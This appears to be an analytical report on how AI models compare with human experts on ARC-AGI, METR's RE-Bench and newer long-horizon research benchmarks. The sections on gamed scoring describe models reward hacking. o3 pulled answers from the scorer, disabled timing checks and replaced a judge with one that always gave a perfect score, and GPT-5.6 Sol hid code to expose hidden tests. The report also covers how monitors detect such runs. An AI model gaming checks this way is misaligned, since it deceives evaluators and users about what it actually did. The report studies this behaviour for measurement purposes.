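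Systems in the 2025 competition did much worse. Entries had 12 hours to solve 240 puzzles, or three minutes each, on four modest graphics processors with no internet access. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists the budget as $50 of computing for 120 puzzles. The best of the 1,455 teams, NVARC from Nvidia, scored 24%. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on large numbers of artificial puzzles.

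Gemini 3 Deep Think cost over 30 times as much per puzzle as the competition allowed. But the budget doesn't explain the whole difference, because competitors also couldn't use the large commercial models, which run only on their owners' computers. In 2025, a small, cheap system could get as far as 24%, still well below an average person's score.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games, one of which is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, and the prompt given to models adds little beyond telling them that they are playing a game and should try to win. The first level of each game is easy enough to teach the basic idea, and later levels combine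 what the player has learned.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the test, lists four abilities that the games require: exploring, working out how the game behaves, choosing a goal, and planning how to reach it. The earlier versions mainly tested whether the solver could work out a rule from the examples provided.

The score depends on how many actions a model needs as well as on whether it finishes. For each completed level,

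level score = (baseline actions ÷ the model's actions)², up to 115%

The baseline is the number of actions the median person took, among those who completed the level. If that person needed 10 actions and the model takes 20, the model gets 25%. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between them.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth and add up to 15. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or about 47%. Completing levels unusually fast cannot make up for unfinished ones, because the game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The total score is the average over all games.

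ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people in San Francisco. The foundation's paper gives 486, and the reason for the difference is unclear. About ten people tried each game once, and a game stayed in the test only if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize first used the second-best player on each level as the baseline, but switched to the median after finding that a single lucky choice could affect a score too much.

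Many people failed to finish the games. ARC Prize's results for the 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest. The private games, which ARC Prize uses to score models, are even harder.

### How the harness changes the score

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider's settings |
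|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

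OpenAI had raised the issue in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one public game, no frontier model had got past the first level in the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. In the human study, 8 of 11 people had completed the same game. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol's overall score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. That is nearly a fivefold rise, but OpenAI said its scores had tripled, so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

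Chollet accepted such settings as fair if developers had not created them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer could use them. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark, and an experiment in the foundation's paper shows why, since much of the skill came from the people who wrote the harness. Researchers at Duke University had built it around three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

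Astra's results suggest that memory matters more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter, but 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort in the Standard harness. Within the Standard harness, it also did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low reasoning (17.5%), possibly because a model without hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in notes it keeps.

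The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats them all alike. With it, the best score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about half a year. There is a good case for using the Provider Adapter to compare models with people. People playing these games remember why they made their last move, so a model that loses its reasoning after every action is at a disadvantage.

### What 62.7% and 100% mean in human terms

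ARC Prize says that a score of 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the median person who completed it. But level scores go up to 115%, so a model can score 100% overall even if it is slightly less efficient on some levels, as long as it makes up for it on others. At its maximum reasoning setting in the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 98.6% and used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

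A typical person would score far below 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The human baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck, and most attempts at the public games ended before the last level. To score 100%, a person would have to match the median person's efficiency and finish every game, including some that most players could not finish. Probably very few people, if any, could finish them all.

ARC Prize does not give an average individual score comparable to Astra's 62.7%, but its table of public games allows an estimate. A player's score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels they completed. Applying that limit to the plays in the table, with the most generous assumption about results the table omits, gives an average of at most about 64%. The true average must be lower, because people who took more actions than the median lost points. Since the private games are also harder, Astra's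 62.7% on the semi-private set is probably above the average person's score and therefore within the human range.

It is much less clear how Astra compares with the best individuals. Participants tried about nine games per session, so nobody in the study took the whole test. A few people may be able to finish nearly every game. If so, 62.7% would be well below the best human performance, and 99.9% would be close to it or above it.

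Astra also cost far more than a person. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they finished.

### New abilities or chosen failures

Models scored near zero on each version at launch. The puzzles may have exposed an ability that models lacked, or ARC Prize may only have looked for puzzles that models failed. At the launch of ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, said that it focuses on tasks that are "relatively easy for humans, yet hard, or impossible, for AI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Choosing tasks this way should produce low scores at launch, whether or not the tasks have anything else in common.

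ARC Prize found that models tested on ARC-AGI-2 could consistently find and apply a rule when a puzzle had only one or very few, but struggled when several rules interacted. Vahdati and colleagues found that scores fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 for every kind of system, and they infer a shared weakness in combining rules. That inference is weaker than it looks, because ARC Prize had removed the puzzles that brute force could solve and written new ones based on the failures of reasoning models. These changes would probably have lowered scores for every kind of system even if each kind had a different weakness.

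Selection also affects how easy the puzzles look for people. A puzzle that only one person in ten can solve still has about a 26% chance of being solved by at least two of ten testers, which is enough for it to count as solvable by humans. A set in which every puzzle has two solvers can therefore include some that are very hard for most people, as the results on ARC-AGI-3's public games confirm.

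ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence for a missing ability. Each game had to be one that people could finish and random play could not, but there was no requirement that frontier models fail it. Some makers of exam questions do set such a requirement, which is known as adversarial filtering. ARC Prize chose the format with the weaknesses of AI in mind, but a biased choice of individual games seems unlikely to have pushed every frontier model below 1%. Even so, the missing ability may have been narrower than exploring and learning in general. The harness results suggest that part of it was keeping track of one's own reasoning over many moves, which software can do for the model.

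The rapid rise in scores could reflect a better ability to adapt to new tasks or training on similar puzzles. The foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained their models on so many similar puzzles that the first two versions no longer tested adaptation. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colour codes in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. This shows that the model knew the format, but not how much that knowledge raised its score. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, which should make such preparation less useful. Astra still did very well on the private games, which is some evidence of a real gain in learning unfamiliar games.

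The choice of tasks explains much of why scores began near zero, but not why they later rose on private games. The tests also can't show how large people's advantage over AI is on tasks in general. The foundation calls the gap they measure "definitionally a moving target".

### Time below on the three versions

| Version | Released | AI entered the human range | Time below |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | December 2024 | about 5 years |
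| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | February 2026, or late 2025 | 9 to 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026 | 5 to 6 months |

The time AI models spent below human performance fell by roughly a factor of ten from the first version of ARC-AGI to the third, but the later tests were not necessarily easier for AI. The time is counted from each test's release, and the second and third versions came out when models could already reason at length and were improving quickly.

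If the count starts on the same date for all three tests, the order reverses and the later versions look harder. Had Chollet published them all in November 2019, AI would presumably have taken about five years to enter the human range on ARC-AGI-1, a little over six on ARC-AGI-2 and nearly seven on ARC-AGI-3. AI entered the range on ARC-AGI-2 about 14 months after it did so on ARC-AGI-1, and on ARC-AGI-3 about 7 months after that.

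## Research engineering under a time limit on RE-Bench

RE-Bench gives people eight hours to work on a single problem in machine-learning research, whereas people took an average of 2.7 minutes over an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, released the benchmark in November 2024 and tested human experts and agents on it. An agent is a model run in a loop with tools, so it can write a program, run it, read the result and try again.

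In 2024, AI agents were well ahead of human experts when the time limit was two hours and well behind when it was 32 hours. By February 2026, one model had reached the average expert's eight-hour score in almost every run. It is less clear whether any model has passed the best expert.

### The seven problems

RE-Bench has seven environments, each with a research problem, some starting code and a program that computes the score. The participant has to:

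- speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing the model that comes out
- write a fast kernel, which is a small program that runs on a graphics processor
- repair a small language model with shuffled embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words
- run a scaling-law experiment, which uses small training runs to predict how a larger one will turn out
- build a model that fills in missing words, using only a few permitted operations
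- train GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to answer questions
- write software that helps a language model solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust

The scores are continuous. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a post on LessWrong, gives the rules for the fine-tuning script. The score is the logarithm of the running time in seconds, so cutting the time from 200 seconds to 100 improves the score as much as cutting it from 100 to 50. A faster script is valid only if it still produces nearly the same model. The scoring program checks this by adding up the differences between the new model's parameters and the original's, which must total less than 5.3.

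A problem like this has no perfect score, so a brilliant engineer can stand out from a good one. That makes RE-Bench better suited than the ARC puzzles to measuring the upper part of the human range. The seven problems use different units, so METR converts the results to a common scale before averaging them.

The human results come from 71 eight-hour attempts by more than 60 experts, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). There were about ten attempts per problem, and most of the experts must have made only one. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe METR's human testers as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. Someone who has never programmed would presumably make no progress, so the bottom of the human range on RE-Bench is close to the score of the untouched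 starting code.

### Two hours, eight hours and 32 hours

Stanford HAI reports the 2024 results by time budget, the total working time allowed on a problem. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents ran on OpenAI's o1-preview and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

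"Four times as high" compares scores on METR's common scale, so it does not mean that the agents' code ran four times as fast. The ratio depends on where the scale has its zero, so which side was ahead at each time budget is more informative than the size of the ratio.

Nobody worked on a problem for 32 hours. METR combines several attempts into one budget:

time budget = time limit per attempt × number of attempts

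The score for a time budget is the best score among the attempts that fit within it. With a 32-hour budget, an agent limited to two hours per attempt gets 16 attempts, and one limited to 30 minutes gets 64. The experts' attempts lasted eight hours, so their 32-hour result is the best of four attempts, usually by four different people. One expert working on a single attempt for 32 hours might do better or worse than the best member of such a group.

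The two-hour result probably makes people look slower than they are. Their attempts lasted eight hours, so the two-hour scores presumably come from partway through. Someone with eight hours may well spend the first two reading the code and starting a slow experiment, and would plan differently with a two-hour deadline.

### Why the curves crossed

Agents read and write code much faster than people, which gives them an early lead, but people benefit more from extra time. An expert in the sixth hour of an attempt can use what they learned in the first five. An agent that restarts from scratch learns nothing from its earlier attempts, so more time only gives it more chances to produce a good result.

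Those chances soon lose their value. Suppose an agent's score on one attempt is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average best score over *k* attempts is then

k ÷ (k + 1)

This is 0.5 for one attempt, 0.8 for four, 0.94 for 16 and 0.98 for 64. Quadrupling the number of attempts adds 0.3 the first time, 0.14 the second and 0.04 the third.

One long attempt would avoid the restarts, but models in 2024 used the time poorly. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 on a wider set of METR's tasks. In half of them, the model gave up or submitted its work too early.

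Beyond eight hours, people, like the agents, only get more attempts, yet their lead over the agents grew. This is probably because experts differ from one another more than runs of the same model do. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of four attempts is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, so extra attempts help most when scores are widely spread. The 32-hour result, which allows four eight-hour attempts, would then be evidence of a wide range even among trained professionals. Some of that spread surely comes from luck, such as which idea a person tried first.

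### Success rates since 2024

METR later converted the scores into passes and fails so that it could use the problems in a larger study of how model success relates to the time people need. According to Kwa and colleagues, a run passes if it reaches the mean score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* database gives pass rates for 37 models, calculated from METR's published logs.

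| Model released | Model | Runs that reached the average expert's score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 9% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3% |
| April 2025 | o3 | 19% |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 44% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 38% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 35% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 35% |
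| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 25% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

The best pass rate rose from 9% to 97% in 16 months. The 9% is compatible with the near tie at eight hours in 2024, when some of the agents ran on the model that scored 9%. The eight-hour result took the best of many short attempts, whereas the pass rate counts every run. If attempts were independent, a model with a 9% chance of passing each one would have nearly an 80% chance of passing at least once in 16. The real chance would be lower, because a model tends to pass repeatedly on some problems and never on others.

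The pass mark on this measure is the average of the experts' scores, so only roughly half of the experts would have passed, or fewer if a few very high scores pulled the average up. By that standard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about level with a typical expert in September 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 was ahead two months later.

Stanford AIMS Lab does not state how many runs each rate is based on, but its percentages are precise enough to narrow the number down. If each percentage is a simple share of runs, the smallest number of runs that fits is 39 for Claude Opus 4.6 (with 38 passes), 45 for Claude Opus 4.5, 57 for o3 and 89 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These numbers are plausible, since Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times per task. If Claude Opus 4.6 did pass 38 of 39 runs, its true rate could be anywhere between about 87% and 99% given the small sample, which is still clearly above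 the rate for Claude Opus 4.5.

Claude Opus 4.6 may not have faced exactly the same problems as the older models. In January 2026, METR revised its suite of tasks, removing 15 and changing 53, in some cases because they were easy to game. METR mentioned no new pass mark for RE-Bench in its announcement, so the old one probably still applies. But the revision left five tasks with human timings of eight hours or more, down from six. Kwa and colleagues had counted six such tasks in RE-Bench alone, so METR seems to have dropped at least one RE-Bench problem or changed its timing. The Stanford database also lacks results for about 3% of the combinations of model and problem. These differences could explain some of the rise from 62% to 97%, but probably not all of it.

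The 25% for GPT-5.3-Codex is harder to explain. OpenAI released the model in the same month as Claude Opus 4.6, but it did worse than GPT-5 had half a year earlier. The harness could be the cause, since METR runs models in its own software rather than in Codex, which OpenAI builds for them. But when METR tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, the model seemed to do considerably worse than in METR's harness. Another possible cause is METR's rule for runs in which a model games the scoring.

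### Agents that gamed the scoring

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how o3 often got high scores by reward hacking, which means exploiting the scoring program or the set-up of the task instead of solving the problem.

In the kernel problem, the scoring program computes the right answer to check the participant's. One of o3's "kernels" searched the running scoring program for that answer and returned it. It also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the graphics processor, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. In the Rust problem, o3 replaced the function that judges solutions with one that always reported a perfect score. In the fine-tuning problem, it computed the answer in advance and stored it, which made the script look very fast.

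| Problem | Gamed runs found | All runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning script | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Rust contest software | 12 | 28 | 43% |
| Kernel | 6 | 24 | 25% |
| RE-Bench in total | 39 | 128 | 30% |
| HCAST, METR's broader set of software tasks | 8 | 1,087 | 0.7% |

The RE-Bench total leaves out the problem that forbids certain operations. Models often used those operations anyway, but METR could not tell whether they were cheating or had forgotten the rule. On the Rust problem, o3 wrote code in many runs to read the contest answers from files that did not contain them. METR counted this as gaming, but acknowledged that looking for answers that are not there may not really be cheating.

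The true rate could be higher than 30%. METR looked for suspiciously high scores and then read every run on the three problems where it had found gaming, so it could have missed failed attempts at gaming on the others. It had earlier searched for gamed runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) in two ways, by checking for high scores and by having a second model read the transcripts. Both methods caught the same two runs, but the second model caught two that the score check missed, and the score check caught one that the second model missed.

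Gaming was more than 40 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST. The main reason METR suggests is that agents on RE-Bench could read the whole scoring program, which made it easier to bypass and may have given them the idea of doing so. The open scoring that makes RE-Bench useful for measuring gradual progress probably also makes it easy to game. RE-Bench is also harder than HCAST, and METR used a different harness for it, which may also have contributed.

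Misunderstanding does not fully explain o3's cheating. METR showed o3 its own plan for cheating on the kernel problem and asked ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. METR also tried adding instructions to the fine-tuning problem. With the original instructions, o3 described a plan to game the scoring in 80% of runs. The rate was also 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat", 70% when it asked o3 not to reward hack, and 95% when it asked for methods that the designer probably intended. Each version had only 20 runs, so these differences could easily be chance.

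The LessWrong replication found the same behaviour in 10 out of 10 runs on the fine-tuning problem. Telling o3 that it could not just copy the reference model made no difference. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification cut the gamed runs to 3 in 10, a drop too large to attribute to chance. But the sample was small, and another language model decided which runs counted as gamed.

The experts' pay depended on their scores, so they also had a reason to cheat. METR knows of only one who gamed a task in the way the models did. People can cheat in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late, but METR rarely saw this. Cheating therefore probably had little effect on the human scores, so a fair comparison has to remove gamed runs from the models' scores.

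### How METR counts gamed runs

METR counts a run as a failure if the model clearly cheated and the cheating made the run look successful. In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had a monitor based on GPT-5 read 385 runs from HCAST and RE-Bench. The monitor flagged 27, and human reviewers judged that the model had cheated in 14 of them. The monitor had caught 95% of the known cases of cheating in a separate collection.

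METR's main measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Counting those 14 runs as failures lowered the model's result from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, though they were only about 4% of the total. They could matter even more on RE-Bench alone. If the model's 35% pass rate means 20 passes in 57 runs, and all 14 gamed runs were on RE-Bench, counting them as passes would raise the rate to about 60%. That is an upper limit, since some of the 14 were probably HCAST runs.

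The rule became more important as models improved. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR's estimate for that model was 11.3 hours when gamed runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. The higher estimate is far outside the range METR considers reliable.

It makes sense to treat gamed runs as failures, because a researcher who asks for a faster training script gains nothing from one that skips the training. But a model that cheats may also have been able to solve the problem honestly, in which case its failure doesn't show a lack of skill. If 30% of the runs behind o3's 19% pass rate were gamed and counted as failures, for example, o3 would have passed about 27% of the runs in which it did the work. METR's pass rates are a fair guide to how often a model delivers what the user asked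 for, but they may understate what it is capable of.

This might explain part of the low rate for GPT-5.3-Codex, since METR had found gaming in several of OpenAI's earlier models. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions many cases in GPT-5. But without a count of gamed runs for GPT-5.3-Codex, this is only a guess. Undetected gaming would instead raise a model's pass rate, so the 97% for Claude Opus 4.6 could be too high.

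### How far up the human range

Even if every one of Claude Opus 4.6's passes was honest, its 97% pass rate shows only that it usually matches or beats the average expert. A run that barely reaches the average counts the same as one that doubles it, so a comparison with the best expert would need the continuous scores. Pass marks also hid the progress of early models, as Kwa and colleagues pointed out, because those models' partial solutions mostly counted as zero.

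The pass rates also don't show whether the 2024 result at 32 hours still holds. The pass mark is an average of single eight-hour attempts, while the human score at 32 hours is the best of four. Claude Opus 4.6 might well come out ahead if it also made several attempts.

METR limits models by the amount of text they process rather than by the clock, so the pass mark doesn't compare people and models over the same number of hours. It allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, and the model improved little after the first 5 million. The experts worked for eight hours, but a model may need much more or much less time.

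Stanford HAI reports that by 2024, AI agents had beaten all the tested human experts on one problem, speed at writing custom kernels. But only about ten people attempted each problem, and the best of ten is probably much worse than the world's best kernel programmer.

AI was already within the human range when METR released RE-Bench, so it spent no time below it on this benchmark, as in chess. In METR's tests on the same problems, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 reached the average expert's score in about 1% of runs, which suggests that AI had entered the range by that month at the latest. AI took about two more years to match a typical expert. If no model passed the best expert before Claude Opus 4.6, AI spent at least two and a quarter years within the range, and it may still be there. It could stay there longer on research problems that take more time or have no scoring program for an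 agent to consult.

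## Research tasks that take days or have no automatic score

On RE-Bench in 2024, human experts overtook AI agents once the time budget was long enough. The same happened on PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. People and agents tried to replicate machine-learning papers by rebuilding the experiments and reproducing their results. Agents led in the first few hours, but people were ahead by 48 hours.

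The models behind those agents are now well out of date. Newer agents can work productively for a day or more, and they have matched or beaten published results on some problems with a clear score. People still seem to do better on tasks that require judging whether an idea is worth pursuing or a finding is worth publishing. The human lead has therefore probably moved to less well-defined work, though few of the newer tests compare people and agents on the same long task.

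### Agents that keep improving for days

*EdgeBench* (2026) has 134 tasks, each with at least 12 hours of work for an agent. It comes from ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the company behind TikTok. The tasks include analysing scientists' data, changing large programs, writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and playing games that people need tens of hours to master. The recorded effort of human experts averages 57.2 hours per task, with a maximum of 320 hours.

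An agent can run its own tests any number of times. It can also submit its work to a separate judge, which checks the work against hidden cases or criteria and returns a score or comments. The harness also scores the work at fixed intervals without telling the agent, which gives a curve of performance over time.

Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made three 12-hour runs at each task. The curves for single tasks are irregular, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs, but the average over all tasks is smooth and closely follows

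S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid ÷ t)^β)

Here S(t) is the best score so far after *t* hours, S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time the agent takes to reach half of S_max, and β sets how steeply the score rises. If t_mid were 3 hours and β were 1, an agent would reach 80% of its ceiling after 12 hours, 89% after 24 and 96% after 72.

Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12-hour runs to within about one point. The same formula fitted 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18 tasks. Other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for this formula, so the exact formula matters less than the smooth rise.

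A smooth rise doesn't prove that an agent is learning, because an agent that forgot everything between attempts could produce one too. As in the RE-Bench example, the average best score over *k* independent attempts can follow k ÷ (k + 1), which is the same curve with β = 1 and t_mid equal to the length of one attempt.

In a direct comparison, agents did better with one continuous run than with independent restarts, which is stronger evidence of learning. A longer memory also helped them retain what they had learned. People gained on the 2024 agents partly because those agents kept starting again, so the improvement from continuous runs removes one of the main reasons for the human lead at long time budgets. ByteDance Seed estimates that learning speed has doubled about every three months among models released since September 2025.

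The expert hours show how large the tasks are, but not what score a person would reach after 12 or 72 hours, so they can't be used to place the agents within the human range. The agents' unfinished tasks don't show that humans are ahead either, because ByteDance Seed looked for tasks with ceilings that no current agent could reach.

### Matching published results in about a day

Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index*, updated in October 2026, compares agents with outside results on four tasks in language-model research. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Agents get 12 to 30 hours for each task. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting point, 0.5 means matching a chosen reference result, and 1 is the theoretical best.

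| Task | Time | Reference result, worth 0.5 | Best agent's result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress 100 MB of Wikipedia | 24 hours | 1.2435 bits per byte, from the published program NNCP | 1.2505, Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.50 |
| Train a small language model | 24 hours | 0.85 bits per byte, from a 2019 paper | 0.8232, Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.54 |
| Improve software that uses a model to grade apps | 12 hours | 93.6%, the highest agreement between two human annotators | 81.46%, GPT-6 Sol | 0.23 |
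| Improve a model's answers to financial questions | 30 hours | 59.42%, from the model Muse Spark 1.2 | 44.53%, Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |

Training a small language model is the only task on which any agent beat the reference, and three of the 27 models did so. The task is scored in bits per byte, the amount of information needed to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. But the reference dates from 2019, and the strongest agents used techniques that human researchers published later, such as rotary position embeddings, which tell a model the position of each word. The 2019 researchers also worked under different conditions. Beating their result shows that an agent can combine known methods well in a day, but not that it can beat a researcher who knows the same methods.

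The other references aren't measures of human research skill either. The 93.6% is how often two people agree when they grade apps. A human engineer who had to get such grades out of the same small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, might also score well below that. On the financial questions, the reference is another AI model. A score of 0.5 on the index therefore doesn't indicate human-level performance.

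On the financial task, 20 of the 27 agents failed to improve the model they started with. Claude Fable 5.1 trained two new versions, found that neither gave better answers, and submitted the original model with better instructions. That raised the score from 35.38% to 39.99%, more than most of the agents achieved by training. Claude Opus 5 did better by finding that the original model left out a required piece of information in about 84% of its early search calls, and generating training examples to correct this.

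Running more experiments did not reliably help. In the language-model task, GPT-5.6 Sol recorded 114 trials and finished behind most models, while Claude Fable 5.1 recorded 47 and almost matched the reference. Vals AI attributes the differences to which ideas the agents tried, how long they trained them, and how carefully they chose the final version, so judgement seems to separate good agents from mediocre ones even on tasks with an automatic score.

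Anthropic reports a much more lopsided result on its own task of making a piece of training code run faster. It says a skilled person needs 4 to 8 hours to make the code four times as fast, while Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, which is 5.7 doublings of speed against 2. This is the company's own figure, and the human result covers at most a day's work, so it does not show how much faster the best engineer could make the code in a week. Even so, the margin is hard to dismiss if the task is fair. Speeding up code is also work on which an agent can measure its progress every few minutes.

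### Questions without a scoring program

Agents have done worse when a person judges the research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents work on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. These are only two cases, and the authors might also have rejected a capable human newcomer's work. Still, one would expect this pattern if the human lead had moved from engineering to research.

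An earlier test of Claude Mythos Preview had a similar result. *METR*, a profile of the organisation on the hugobowne site, describes an unpublished machine-learning problem with five key insights, which an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to find, test and apply. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. But Mythos Preview was a poor judge of which ideas were good, did too little to test its hypotheses, and drew overconfident conclusions.

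METR has since built such judgement into its tests. In November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, says the update adds open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

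The philosophy result is the more informative of the two because people did the same task. Many human researchers might fail to design an evaluation that METR's staff, who design them for a living, would want to use. Scoring arguments is also a narrow task that takes little engineering, so a lack of time or computing power is unlikely to explain the models' failure.

METR (2026) had used a set of rated conceptual arguments in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release. METR had access to the model for ten working days and gave it five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The main question was whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that the model is "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers" and says the findings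 from outside testing were consistent with this. METR drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

### How much messiness costs

Research differs from most benchmark tasks in many ways besides the lack of an automatic score. To measure the effect of these differences, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make a task "messy", such as a novel situation, a limited resource that the agent can use up, or a need to coordinate with others in real time. They gave each task from RE-Bench and HCAST one point for every feature it had. The average was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

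On HCAST, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not. But progress was about equally fast on cleaner and messier tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups over 2023 and 2024.

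If both findings hold, messiness acts like a delay. A gain of 40 points in two years is 20 points a year, so a feature that lowers success by 8 points sets agents back by about five months. A research paper has 6 to 12 more messy features than the average task in the study, which would put agents between two and five years further behind. This estimate is rough because it applies the figures to tasks much messier than any Kwa and colleagues tested, and because success rates don't rise in a straight line. Still, it shows how agents could improve steadily on every kind of task while people kept a long lead on the messiest ones.

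Critics doubt that such tests reveal much about real work. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in a workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that METR's measurements are almost no help in predicting whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He bases this partly on differences between the tests and real work that Kwa and colleagues had themselves acknowledged, such as how few of the test tasks are ones where a single mistake has serious consequences.

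People who know a project can also work much faster than the skilled newcomers who usually supply human baselines. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own maintainers to work through five issues from METR's software. Agents' results were roughly in line with the contractors' times, so an agent that can handle a five-hour task for a newcomer may be doing what someone who knows the code could do in an hour or much less.

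### Why long tasks are hard to measure

METR's horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. It is hard to extend to tasks of several days because a good estimate needs many long tasks, including some that the model fails. According to Lee, METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left too few failures to set an upper limit.

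Cheating makes the problem worse. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in its usual harness. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
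|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data on several long tasks, which matter most for a high estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

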